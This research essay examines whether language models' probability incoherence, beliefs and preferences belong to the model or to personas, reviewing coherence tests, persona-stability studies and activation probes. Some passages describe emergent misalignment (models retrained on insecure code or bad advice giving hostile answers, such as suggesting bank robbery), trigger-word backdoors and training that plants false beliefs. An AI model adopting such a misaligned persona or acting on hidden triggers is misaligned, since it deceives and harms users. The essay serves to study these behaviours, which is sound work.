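With $N = 8$ and $b = 1$, the reasoner reports $0.8\theta + 0.1$ on average. Suppose its underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.7 for rain or cold. It will report 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66 on average, so the second sum is $0.5 + 0.26 - 0.66 = 0.1$ instead of zero. The extra 0.1 is $b/(N+2b)$, which is added to every reported probability. These additions cancel when a sum has as many negative terms as positive ones, but two more positive terms than negative ones leave an excess of 0.2. If the reasoner imagines no cases at all, it reports 0.5 for everything, and the deviations reach their maximums of 0.5 for a surplus of one positive term and 1 for a surplus of two.

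The same reasoner passes the simplest coherence test. Its reports average $0.8\theta + 0.1$ for a claim and $0.8(1-\theta) + 0.1$ for its denial, which sum to 1, so a researcher who compared only claims and their denials would find no incoherence.

In a rival theory by Costello and Watts, the reasoner miscounts some of the imagined cases. If it misreads each case with probability $d$, its average report is $(1-2d)\theta + d$, which has the same form as the Bayesian Sampler's. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their results don't distinguish the theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next token can be seen as a kind of Bayesian inference from the prompt, but they offer this link as a conjecture. On either theory, there could be a single believer who has coherent credences but reports them by a faulty method.

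A mixture of personas can reproduce the Bayesian Sampler's averages, but only if it includes an incoherent member. If a coherent persona answers $\theta$ 80% of the time and a respondent who always says 0.5 answers the rest, the average is again $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Repeated answers to the same question would distinguish this mixture from the Bayesian Sampler. The mixture's answers would vary most for very likely or very unlikely events, where its two members differ most. Zhu and Griffiths instead found the most variation when the average was near 0.5. Their finding is no evidence against a mixture of coherent personas who disagree, since numbers between 0 and 1 can't vary much when their average is close to 0 or 1.

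### Seven newer models

Those four models are old and had to answer without reasoning first. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven much newer models that could reason before answering. He was interested in plans for safe AI systems that would combine many separate probability judgments, which could go wrong if the judgments were inconsistent with each other.

One of his questions concerns an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The model reads reports from three news sources, the sources' track records, and how often careful and careless sources are right. One call asks for the probability that the plant will close. Others ask how likely it is that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, and how likely closure is if the Gazette is careful or careless. The correct answers fit the law of total probability:

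$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the probability he calculated from its other answers. He measured the gap, which he calls the residual, in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, with a separate call for each prompt.

Other items were about which fault a pump had, or whether a claim made up of several parts was true. Some items gave every probability as a number, while others used words such as "usually", so the model had to choose a number. For 60 of the items, Potash asked each question in three wordings, including "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". He counts a model's residual as rewording noise if it scatters around zero as the wording changes, and as persistent if it stays away from zero.

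| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Mean gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 3.5 |
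| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 6.1 |

The mean residual measures the size of violations but not their direction. The persistent residual is a root mean square, so a few large violations can raise it above the mean residual. This happened with DeepSeek, which was almost exactly right on most items.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise. But GLM's violations mostly scatter around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's violations tend to persist across repeated answers, so averaging would not remove them. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two models' intervals overlap and rest on just 83 cases.

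All seven models did well on plain calculations and simpler checks. For example, their probabilities for the possible faults in a pump nearly always summed to about 1. The largest violations came when claims had several linked parts and the evidence was described only in words. The mean residual there was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't predict better coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900.

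### Whether personas could explain the violations

Different personas answering in different calls could produce rewording noise, but they can't explain it on items that state every probability. All coherent personas who accept the stated figures and update by Bayes' theorem must reach the same answer on these items. Yet rewording noise on them was 0.63 for Grok, 0.45 for GLM and 0.40 for Gemini, probably because of slips in reasoning. Personas could explain more of the noise where the evidence is verbal, because one persona may take "usually" to mean 70% and another 90%. Noise was higher on the verbal items for six of the seven models, though a single persona that interpreted "usually" differently each time would produce the same result.

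Persistent violations seem to be stronger evidence against a mixture, but they don't rule one out, for two reasons. The first is that Potash's calculation multiplies answers from separate calls, so even coherent personas can fail it on average, as Clara and Dev did with interest rates and house prices.

This loophole is fairly narrow. Gemini's persistent residual of 0.28 is about 7 percentage points near 50%. To produce that gap, two equally weighted personas would have to disagree by about 53 points on both how likely the Gazette is to be careful and how much its carefulness would matter. Near 10%, the same residual is only 2.5 points, and disagreements of about 32 points would be enough. With any number of personas, the gap can't exceed the product of the standard deviations of their credences on the two matters. Repeating the separate questions many times would therefore show how much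 of a violation personas could explain.

Measuring in log-odds can also produce a violation even when each persona is coherent. Suppose two personas agree that the Gazette is as likely to be careful as careless. One gives closure a probability of 0.95 if the Gazette is careful and 0.85 if it is careless, and the other gives 0.55 and 0.45. Their direct answers are 0.9 and 0.5. If each question is equally likely to reach either persona, independently of the other questions, the probability calculated from the conditional answers is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.7 half the time and 0.5 a quarter of the time. The direct answers and the calculated probabilities both average 0.7, so there is no violation on the probability scale. In log-odds, however, the direct answers average 1.10 and the calculated probabilities average 0.97, which leaves a persistent difference of 0.13.

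Potash repeated his main comparison in percentage points and got the same ranking of models. That check concerns the average size of the gaps, so it doesn't show how much of the persistent part would remain after the change of scale. A researcher could avoid both problems by asking how likely it is that the Gazette is careful *and* the plant will close, and then averaging the probabilities directly.

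Some of the persistent violations can't be differences of opinion, because they occurred on items that stated every probability. DeepSeek's persistent residual on those items was 0.36. In another part of the study, Potash gave models a table of batteries from two production lines and asked what the success rate would be if every battery were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The right answer was 0.605, because technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from one line. DeepSeek answered all the component questions correctly but confused a correlation with an effect. GLM made the same kind of mistake on the same table.

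Within every model, errors were larger when residuals were larger. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when it was below 0.1. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when two figures for the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. Disagreement between personas would also produce some of it. But together with the errors on fully specified items, the correlation suggests that the violations are more often mistakes than conflicts of opinion.

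The mistakes also differ between models. On the same questions, Haiku's direct answers were on average higher than the calculated figures and Gemini's were lower. A distortion shared by all models, such as the Bayesian Sampler's pull towards 0.5, would have moved both models' answers in the same direction.

### Consistency within and between conversations

A mixture of personas should contradict itself less within a conversation than between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities both in separate conversations and in a single one, but within one conversation a model can match its earlier answers whichever persona is speaking. Smolin and Wilder came closer to ruling out that kind of matching. They had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about a case without stating a probability, then drew several independent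 answers about the outcome's probability from each piece. About half of the variation in the answers was between pieces of reasoning, and the rest was between answers that followed the same reasoning.

The instructions didn't ask for a number in the reasoning, so the answers couldn't have matched by copying one. But they did share an argument, and a pessimistic argument about one patient would produce the same clustering as a pessimistic persona. To tell the two apart, the researchers could have followed each piece of reasoning with a question about an unrelated patient. Pessimism should carry over to the new patient if it came from a persona, but not if it came from an argument about the first patient's test results.

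A model's stated beliefs can also change within a single conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to arguments. Counting every change as a new persona would make it impossible to test the theory that rationality norms apply to personas.

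### When a prompt fixes the persona

If contradictions between conversations come from changes of persona, assigning the same persona every time should reduce them. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, though they studied intentions and behaviour rather than probabilities. They checked whether a model's stated intentions predicted what it did, and varied settings such as the temperature and the system prompt. One test, modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, measured whether a model gave in to social pressure.

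When the model stated its intention and took the test in one conversation, the correlation between the two was 0.47, about as high as in people. In separate conversations it fell to −0.07. When the researchers gave the models 30 different character descriptions and used the same description in both conversations, the correlation rose only to 0.09. Across all four behaviours they studied, nine of the 11 models lost the link between words and behaviour in separate conversations, and the descriptions restored it in none of them.

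The personas did make the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. This makes it hard to identify a persona by asking the model about itself, because the self-description can stay the same while the behaviour changes. The result is only moderate evidence against the persona explanation, though, because a description of someone's job and background may not determine the relevant trait, which is how they respond to social pressure.

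In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play someone with weak, moderate or strong signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each character filled in a 36-point questionnaire in 50 separate conversations for each version of the prompt. The assigned character accounted for 92% of the variation in scores, and differences between conversations under identical conditions for about 7%. The 92% figure is high partly because the characters were so different, with average scores of 1, 19 and 29.

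The scores with no assigned character are more informative. DeepSeek's had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so its default answers to the questionnaire were inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's standard deviation was only 0.9, about the same as when it played an assigned character (0.8 to 1.2). At least on this questionnaire, there is little sign that Claude switches between personas by default.

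Even so, the default persona's answers and behaviour didn't match. Averaged over the seven models, it scored 14.7 on the questionnaire but 2.2 when other models rated its account of a working day. The assigned characters also weakened in longer conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, ratings of the strong-ADHD character fell by 3.5 points, while its own questionnaire answers barely changed. Those answers may have stayed steady because the model could still consult the character description when it filled in the questionnaire.

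Other studies have found much less stability. *PICon* (2026) repeated basic personal questions in a new session to test several systems built to play a particular person. The systems' average consistency scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), models with an assigned persona still changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt's wording or the temperature changed. Mathematics questions, which leave little room for differences of opinion, were the least stable. Accuracy was substantially lower in unstable settings, and Potash's study also linked instability to mistakes.

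A prompt can also name a whole group of people, which allows a different test of consistency. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models to answer survey questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration as members of various American groups. A model's answers for a broad group, such as women, should match the weighted average of its answers for the narrower groups that make it up. The models' answers often failed this test and underrepresented minority opinions.

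Training for accuracy may favour the most common answer. Suppose 60% of older women and 20% of younger women would say yes to a question, and the groups are equally large. A model that always gives a group's most common answer will say yes for every older woman and no for every younger one, which makes 50% yes in total. Asked to answer as "a woman", it will say yes 0% of the time, because only 40% of women would say yes. The fault is in the model's forecasts of what groups of people say, so it counts against the model as a predictor of text, although no individual persona has contradicted itself.

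### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested probability identities like Zhu and Griffiths's while holding the persona fixed. A researcher could ask a model for the probabilities of rain, of cold without rain, and of rain or cold in separate conversations at temperature 1. The researcher would assign no persona in some conversations and, in others, one of several personas whose outlook bears on the question, such as a cheerful or a gloomy forecaster.

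| If the violations come from … | Average violation with no assigned persona | Average violation with a fixed persona |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed-weight mixture of coherent personas | None | None |
| coherent personas whose weights change with the question | Some | None |
| a faulty way of judging probabilities that all personas share | Some | Some |

Both persona explanations also predict smaller contradictions between individual pairs of answers when a prompt fixes the persona. For a fixed-weight mixture, the prompt would have no other effect.

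*Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, a 2025 study of assigned personas, found that a model's default persona also affects how consistently it plays a character, so a model given a vague description of a forecaster may still forecast as its default persona. But if the description gives exact probabilities, the model can just copy them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a middle course. It defines 24 personas by how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, and compares those priorities with the ones that best explain the model's choices. Forecasters could similarly be defined by their general optimism, and separate questions could check that the model had adopted the assigned outlook.

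The experiment should also include a neutral description of the same length, since any added text might make the answers less variable. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, a hundred repeats would give the sum for one pair of events a standard error of about 0.035. With Zhu and Griffiths's 24 pairs, four personas, the neutral description and no description, the experiment would need 43,200 short prompts, which would cost about $110 at the rate Potash paid for GPT-6.1 Sol.

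## Whether representations of truth and preference change with the persona

When a language model plays Charles Darwin, it may say that light travels through an invisible aether, but as the Assistant it says that no aether exists. If all the model's personas share one record of the facts, the model looks like one believer acting a part. If the record changes when the model plays Darwin, the belief seems to belong to the persona.

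The model's answers can't tell us which is right, because both possibilities predict the same words. Some researchers have therefore looked inside the models. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. We can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to a property such as truth. A linear probe gives each point $x$ a score,

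$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

where researchers choose the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ so that, for example, true statements score high and false ones score low. They can also steer a model by adding $w$ to its activations while it runs and seeing how its output changes.

### Finding a persona without reading its answers

Explaining disputed answers by a persona requires evidence of the persona other than those answers, and activations can provide it. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers can find it by comparing the model's activations when it is prompted to show the trait with those when it is prompted to suppress it.

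The best evidence that these directions matter comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its character more broadly. Beckmann and Butlin describe how Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of the unrelated questions it was asked, while versions trained on secure code gave none.

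Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice. A version trained on bad car-maintenance advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions for making money quickly. They searched 2.1 million directions for ones that had become more active, and found one they call a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the retrained versions. They could sometimes use the feature to detect that a kind of training was producing misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers.

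In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much wider range of characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The main dimension ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. The direction from the average role to the Assistant, called the Assistant Axis, is close to this main dimension.

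The axis also shows when a model is leaving its default character. Conversations about the models' own nature or with distressed users moved them away from the Assistant end of the axis. Preventing them from moving too far reduced harmful and bizarre replies. But position on the axis is a matter of degree, so these results don't show that personas have sharp boundaries.

Beckmann and Butlin ran two preliminary experiments on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually turns into a character like Aura. In one, they edited the keys and values that the network had stored for its own earlier replies, shifting them about 15% towards the Assistant, but left the transcript unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a "language model". They also asked 12 questions about experience,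 morality and safety, and had another model rate from 0 to 9 how much the answers resembled Aura's. The edit reduced the average rating from 5.5 to 2.1.

The persona therefore depends partly on traces of the character who spoke earlier, and researchers can change it without changing the text. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's representation of ordinary facts changes too, because none of the questions were about them.

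In the other experiment, Beckmann and Butlin kept the model near the Assistant's end of the axis only while it was writing. While it read the user's messages, its position was almost the same as in the original conversation. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turn. If so, a probe that reads activations during that turn could miss the persona altogether.

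### Facts that change with the conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied the answer "Yes" or "No", and read the activations at that word. Their measure was the total difference in probe score between right and wrong answers:

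$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ s(q_i, \text{right answer}) - s(q_i, \text{wrong answer}) \right].$$

A positive margin means that the right answers look more factual to the probe, and a negative one means that the wrong answers do.

The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that the situation called for, which is usually the true one. They therefore fitted a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it had to pick out the true answer in each.

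Next, they replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

| Questions about … | No conversation | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
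| general facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| the model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| consciousness | 86% | 36% | not reported |
| chakras | 78% | not reported | 0% |

The probe scores followed the same pattern. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but in each conversation the margin for questions on that conversation's topic became negative.

The consciousness result is harder to interpret. The researchers counted "No" as the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), but "you" may refer to someone different by the end of the script, as with the Assistant and Aura. Whether chakras have spiritual powers doesn't depend on who is speaking, so the results on those questions are better evidence that the representation of a fact has changed.

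Reading a science-fiction story about a conscious language model changed the scores less than the conversation did, and reading one about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed them. When a script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing roles, and that its underlying knowledge or beliefs have not changed. It does seem unlikely that each speech changed the model's beliefs. But the scores would also swing if two personas with settled opinions were taking turns.

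The opposite-day control doesn't distinguish between these readings. It guards against a probe that tracks whatever the model is about to say, but not against one that tracks what the speaker sincerely thinks. Someone playing the opposite-day game says that the Earth is larger than the Sun without believing it, so the truth and the speaker's real opinion agree in all the conversations used to fit the probe. The probe could have learned to track either one. The two differ only when the speaker is sincerely wrong, as in the chakras script, where the scores followed the speaker's opinion.

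This also means that the steady scores for general facts are weak evidence of a shared record. A person who believes in chakras usually knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so a probe that tracked only the current character's opinions would also have given steady scores for general facts.

### What playing Darwin leaves unchanged

A better test uses characters who are wrong about many ordinary facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 falsehoods the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If Darwin's beliefs replace the model's, the model should start to represent only the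 first set as true.

When a prompt described the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time. But the prompt did not bring the probe scores for the character's errors into the range of those for true statements. It lowered the scores for all kinds of statements, by 0.91 for the character's errors and 1.88 for the other falsehoods.

Some of that difference may come from the historical setting in general. When 32 biographical facts replaced the description, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.88. Facts from other characters' lives still produced a gap of 0.67. In the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, though, only facts about the right character had this effect.

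Sturgeon and colleagues also retrained the models. To see how firmly a retrained model held a falsehood, they wrote the falsehood into the model's reply and then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the falsehood. The table gives the results for Llama. The change in score is measured on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

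| Training | Change in the falsehoods' score | Defended them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers often withdrew Darwin's errors while still talking like Darwin, as we would expect from an actor. With deeper training, the model also became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths.

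The figures for emergent misalignment are only partly comparable, because the change of 0.28 is for denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them, whereas the other two figures cover 13 kinds of falsehood. Even the change of 0.28 is only about a quarter of the distance from falsehood to truth. The misaligned model also kept defending false claims about neutral facts when those claims' scores had barely changed, so defending a claim is not a reliable sign of believing it.

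Retraining also changes the weights, so these results compare two networks and don't show that one network has a different record of the facts for each persona. No prompt told the misaligned Llama to be evil, and it gave clearly misaligned answers to open-ended questions only 6% of the time, yet its scores had changed. This could mean that training altered a single record that every persona uses. Beckmann and Butlin mention models that turn "evil" only when a trigger word appears. Probing one of these with and without the trigger would compare two personas that share weights.

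The prompted characters provide the best evidence for a single record, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that separated the errors a character would accept from those it would reject, with 95% accuracy. This direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Llama can apparently represent what Darwin would think of the aether separately from whether the aether exists. But the two sets of falsehoods may also have differed in style, which would have made them easier to separate.

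Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, where Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggests that the persona may be inactive. This could weaken their findings, but the results did not change significantly when they moved the statements into the model's own turn. It is harder to rule out that Darwin was never a persona in Beckmann and Butlin's strict sense. If the speaker was the Assistant playing Darwin, the experiment compared the Assistant with itself, and we would expect the representation to stay the same.

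### One scale for opposite preferences

Preferences seem to depend more on the persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had Gemma 3 27B choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model chooses more readily. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the Assistant's activations, and its predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the measured utilities.

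Gilg and colleagues also prompted the model to play Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with Kross's utilities. But when they applied the probe to the model's activations as it played Kross, its predictions correlated weakly but positively with Kross's utilities, at +0.24.

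The reversal was clearer when the researchers compared replies that carried out harmful requests with replies that carried out harmless ones. The probe scored the harmful replies 4.52 points lower on average under the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher under Kross. The scores of a similar probe, fitted to a separate model that only encodes text, did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation alone probably does not explain the change.

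Steering had a large effect on every prompted persona. By adding the Assistant's preference direction to one task and subtracting it from the other, the researchers could move the chance of a persona choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. They could even make Kross choose a helpful task, although the prompt told Kross to hate helping. This is evidence that the direction doesn't measure obedience to the prompt.

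Gemma therefore seems to record different personas' preferences partly on the same scale, though the preferences themselves can still differ. Gilg and colleagues did not find a hidden agent with preferences of its own beneath the personas. If there were one, we might expect every probe's errors to lean towards the same set of preferences. Instead, each probe's errors leaned towards the preferences of whichever persona the researchers had used to fit it.

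It is uncertain how far this extends to other models. When the researchers retrained the larger Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist, the predictions of a probe trained on the Assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and those of a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's. Steering also failed to control Qwen's choices. Gemma's personas may share a scale because a smaller model has less room for separate ones, or because prompting changes a model less than retraining does.

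Their preference probe, fitted only to choices between tasks, also separated true statements from false ones in Gemma, with averages 1.9 standard deviations apart. When a prompt made the model a compulsive liar, the order reversed and the difference became −1.84. A liar who always avoids the truth has to know what it is, so the reversal more plausibly reflects a preference for falsehoods. A direction that looks like a measure of truth may therefore measure what the speaker favours.

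### One believer or many

A probe that reliably separates truths from falsehoods may be reading information that the model doesn't use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have general truth directions alongside others that work only for particular kinds of statement. The general ones are good for detecting falsehoods, but the specific ones are better for changing what a model says. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that a general direction is a blend of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the score on a general probe could stay steady even if the representations that affect the output changed with the persona.

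Behaviour that depends on the persona can also come from a single consistent set of stored information. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a forum post, describes training a model on documents which state that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. Afterwards, the model acted as if it believed the claim only when a prompt told it that it was Qwen3. The two statements are consistent, so a model could store both and still give contradictory answers by correctly looking up what each speaker would say. Alternatively, it may have learned the claim as a fact for one persona only, which would produce the same behaviour.

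*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests testing with harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to role-play them. That would help only with models that do refuse, and misaligned models are the least likely to refuse.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas may use mostly the same circuits, with persona vectors adjusting how those circuits operate. Evidence of shared circuits also doesn't settle whether there is one believer who can play many parts or several who take turns using the same circuits. It matters more whether the Assistant's view of the facts remains in place, and available for reasoning, while another persona is speaking.

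When a model is prompted to play a historical character, its representation of truth mostly seems to stay the same, so the model is a reasonable candidate for the believer on questions such as whether the aether exists. In Gemma, the preferences that guide choices change with the persona, so norms for preferences may fit the persona better. The two kinds of norm could apply to different entities. But a single sentence, such as "you adore cheese", also shifts the preference probe's scores in line with the model's choices, and few people would say that it creates a new agent.

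Researchers could test the harder case by combining two of these experiments. They could replay the chakras script, edit the stored activations to restore the Assistant persona without changing the text, and measure the truth scores again. If the scores returned to normal, the persona caused the inversion. If they stayed inverted, the content of the conversation would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also look for a second direction that still marked the chakra claims as false while the model was playing the believer, and check that the model used it when reasoning. Finding one would be good evidence that both personas share a single record of what is true, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence against this, since the record might take a form that a linear probe can't detect.

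## How to attribute a bias or an inconsistency

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

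When a chatbot makes the same mistake, there are at least four possible diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Who broke which norm | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | The model or the Assistant broke probabilism | The error survives an expert persona, a single conversation and averaging | Better training, or reasoning before answering |
| Accurate depiction | The person depicted broke probabilism, and the model broke no norm | The error rate matches that of real people, and an expert persona answers correctly | None |
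| Wrong persona | The persona broke probabilism, and the model misjudged the request | An expert persona answers correctly, and the user wanted the right answer | A better default persona |
| Pooling | Nobody broke probabilism | The error disappears in a single conversation and in averages | Asking both questions together, or averaging |

Before choosing between these, a researcher should check that the chatbot made a mistake. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the view that people who seem to commit the fallacy understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters. For example, someone might take the first option to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. Rewriting that option as "Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist" removes this reading.

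The researcher also needs a new version of the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT consistently chose the second option when the team first tried the original question. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. Suri and colleagues suspected that further training on human feedback had caused the change.

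### When the reasoning is bad

The clearest recent case is Jev, a model that makes quick decisions for other software and returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a classic conjunction question and an adapted version, 500 times each. Jev always answered the classic question correctly and the adapted one incorrectly, giving the wrong answer an average probability of over 97%. On 30 further scenarios, 54% of its responses were wrong. It got nine of the scenarios wrong every time and eleven right every time.

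Personas are a poor explanation of these errors. Jev's developers trained its probabilities to match how often things turn out to be true, not to predict what somebody would say. The question also asks directly which option is more probable. A coherent persona could rate the wrong option as equally probable at most, so mixing coherent personas shouldn't produce a preference for it. Some errors may not reflect a judgment about probability, though. In two of the scenarios, reversing the order of the options moved Jev's accuracy between 0 and 100%, which looks more like a bias towards one position.

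Large general-purpose models now rarely break the conjunction rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in its English test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Some newer models are still persistently incoherent on harder judgments. Potash adds that the size and direction of these errors vary from item to item, so developers can't remove them with one fixed correction.

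For questions like the Linda problem, developers can avoid the conjunction fallacy by asking the model for the component probabilities and multiplying them in software. If the model gives a probability of 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller, and 0.8 that she is a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the software calculates a probability of 0.04 that she is both, which can't exceed the probability that she is a bank teller because the second factor is at most 1.

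### When the model depicts somebody else's mistake

Suppose a base model has to continue a transcript in which a survey respondent is about to answer the Linda question. If 85% of respondents choose the wrong answer, a model that gives that answer a probability of 0.85 has an expected log loss of 0.6 bits. A model that gives it a probability of only 0.05, because it is wrong, has an expected loss of 3.7 bits. The first model forecasts the text well, even though respondents who choose the wrong answer violate probabilism.

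There is some evidence that models adjust their competence to the character they play. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment by Salewski and colleagues in which models playing experts in a field did better on a reasoning task than models playing non-experts. But the portrayals can be inaccurate. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), assigned personality traits changed the size of several biases, though not always in the direction psychologists have found in people.

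A researcher who offers this diagnosis should therefore compare the model with real people. Suri and colleagues asked about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café. ChatGPT judged "an artist who likes to read" more likely than "an artist" in 18 of 20 conversations, whereas people did so in 10 of 20 answers. If ChatGPT was depicting a typical person, it exaggerated the error. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to "pretend to be an agent who can do anything", to discourage evasive replies. That phrase doesn't indicate how well the agent reasons, so it is hard to say whose judgment they measured.

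The 2018 review cites a study by Charness and colleagues in which fewer people committed the fallacy when they were paid for correct answers. This finding allows a sharper test, because a model that depicts people accurately should also make fewer errors when the prompt says the respondents were paid for correct answers.

### When the model picks the wrong persona

Diagnosing a chatbot's wrong answer requires knowing what the user asked. Suppose a chatbot picks the less probable option, in the voice of a typical person. If the user asked how most people would answer, the chatbot gave the depiction the user wanted. If the user asked which option is more probable, the model simulated the wrong persona.

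Assigning an expert persona helps show whether a chatbot's error comes from a lack of ability. If a chatbot that gets the Linda question wrong gets it right when it answers as a statistician, it had the ability and wasn't using it. However, the word "statistician" may just hint that the question is a trick. The researcher should also try a plain reminder of the conjunction rule with no persona, and an irrelevant expert such as a pastry chef. If the reminder works as well as the statistician persona, the persona may have contributed little to the improvement.

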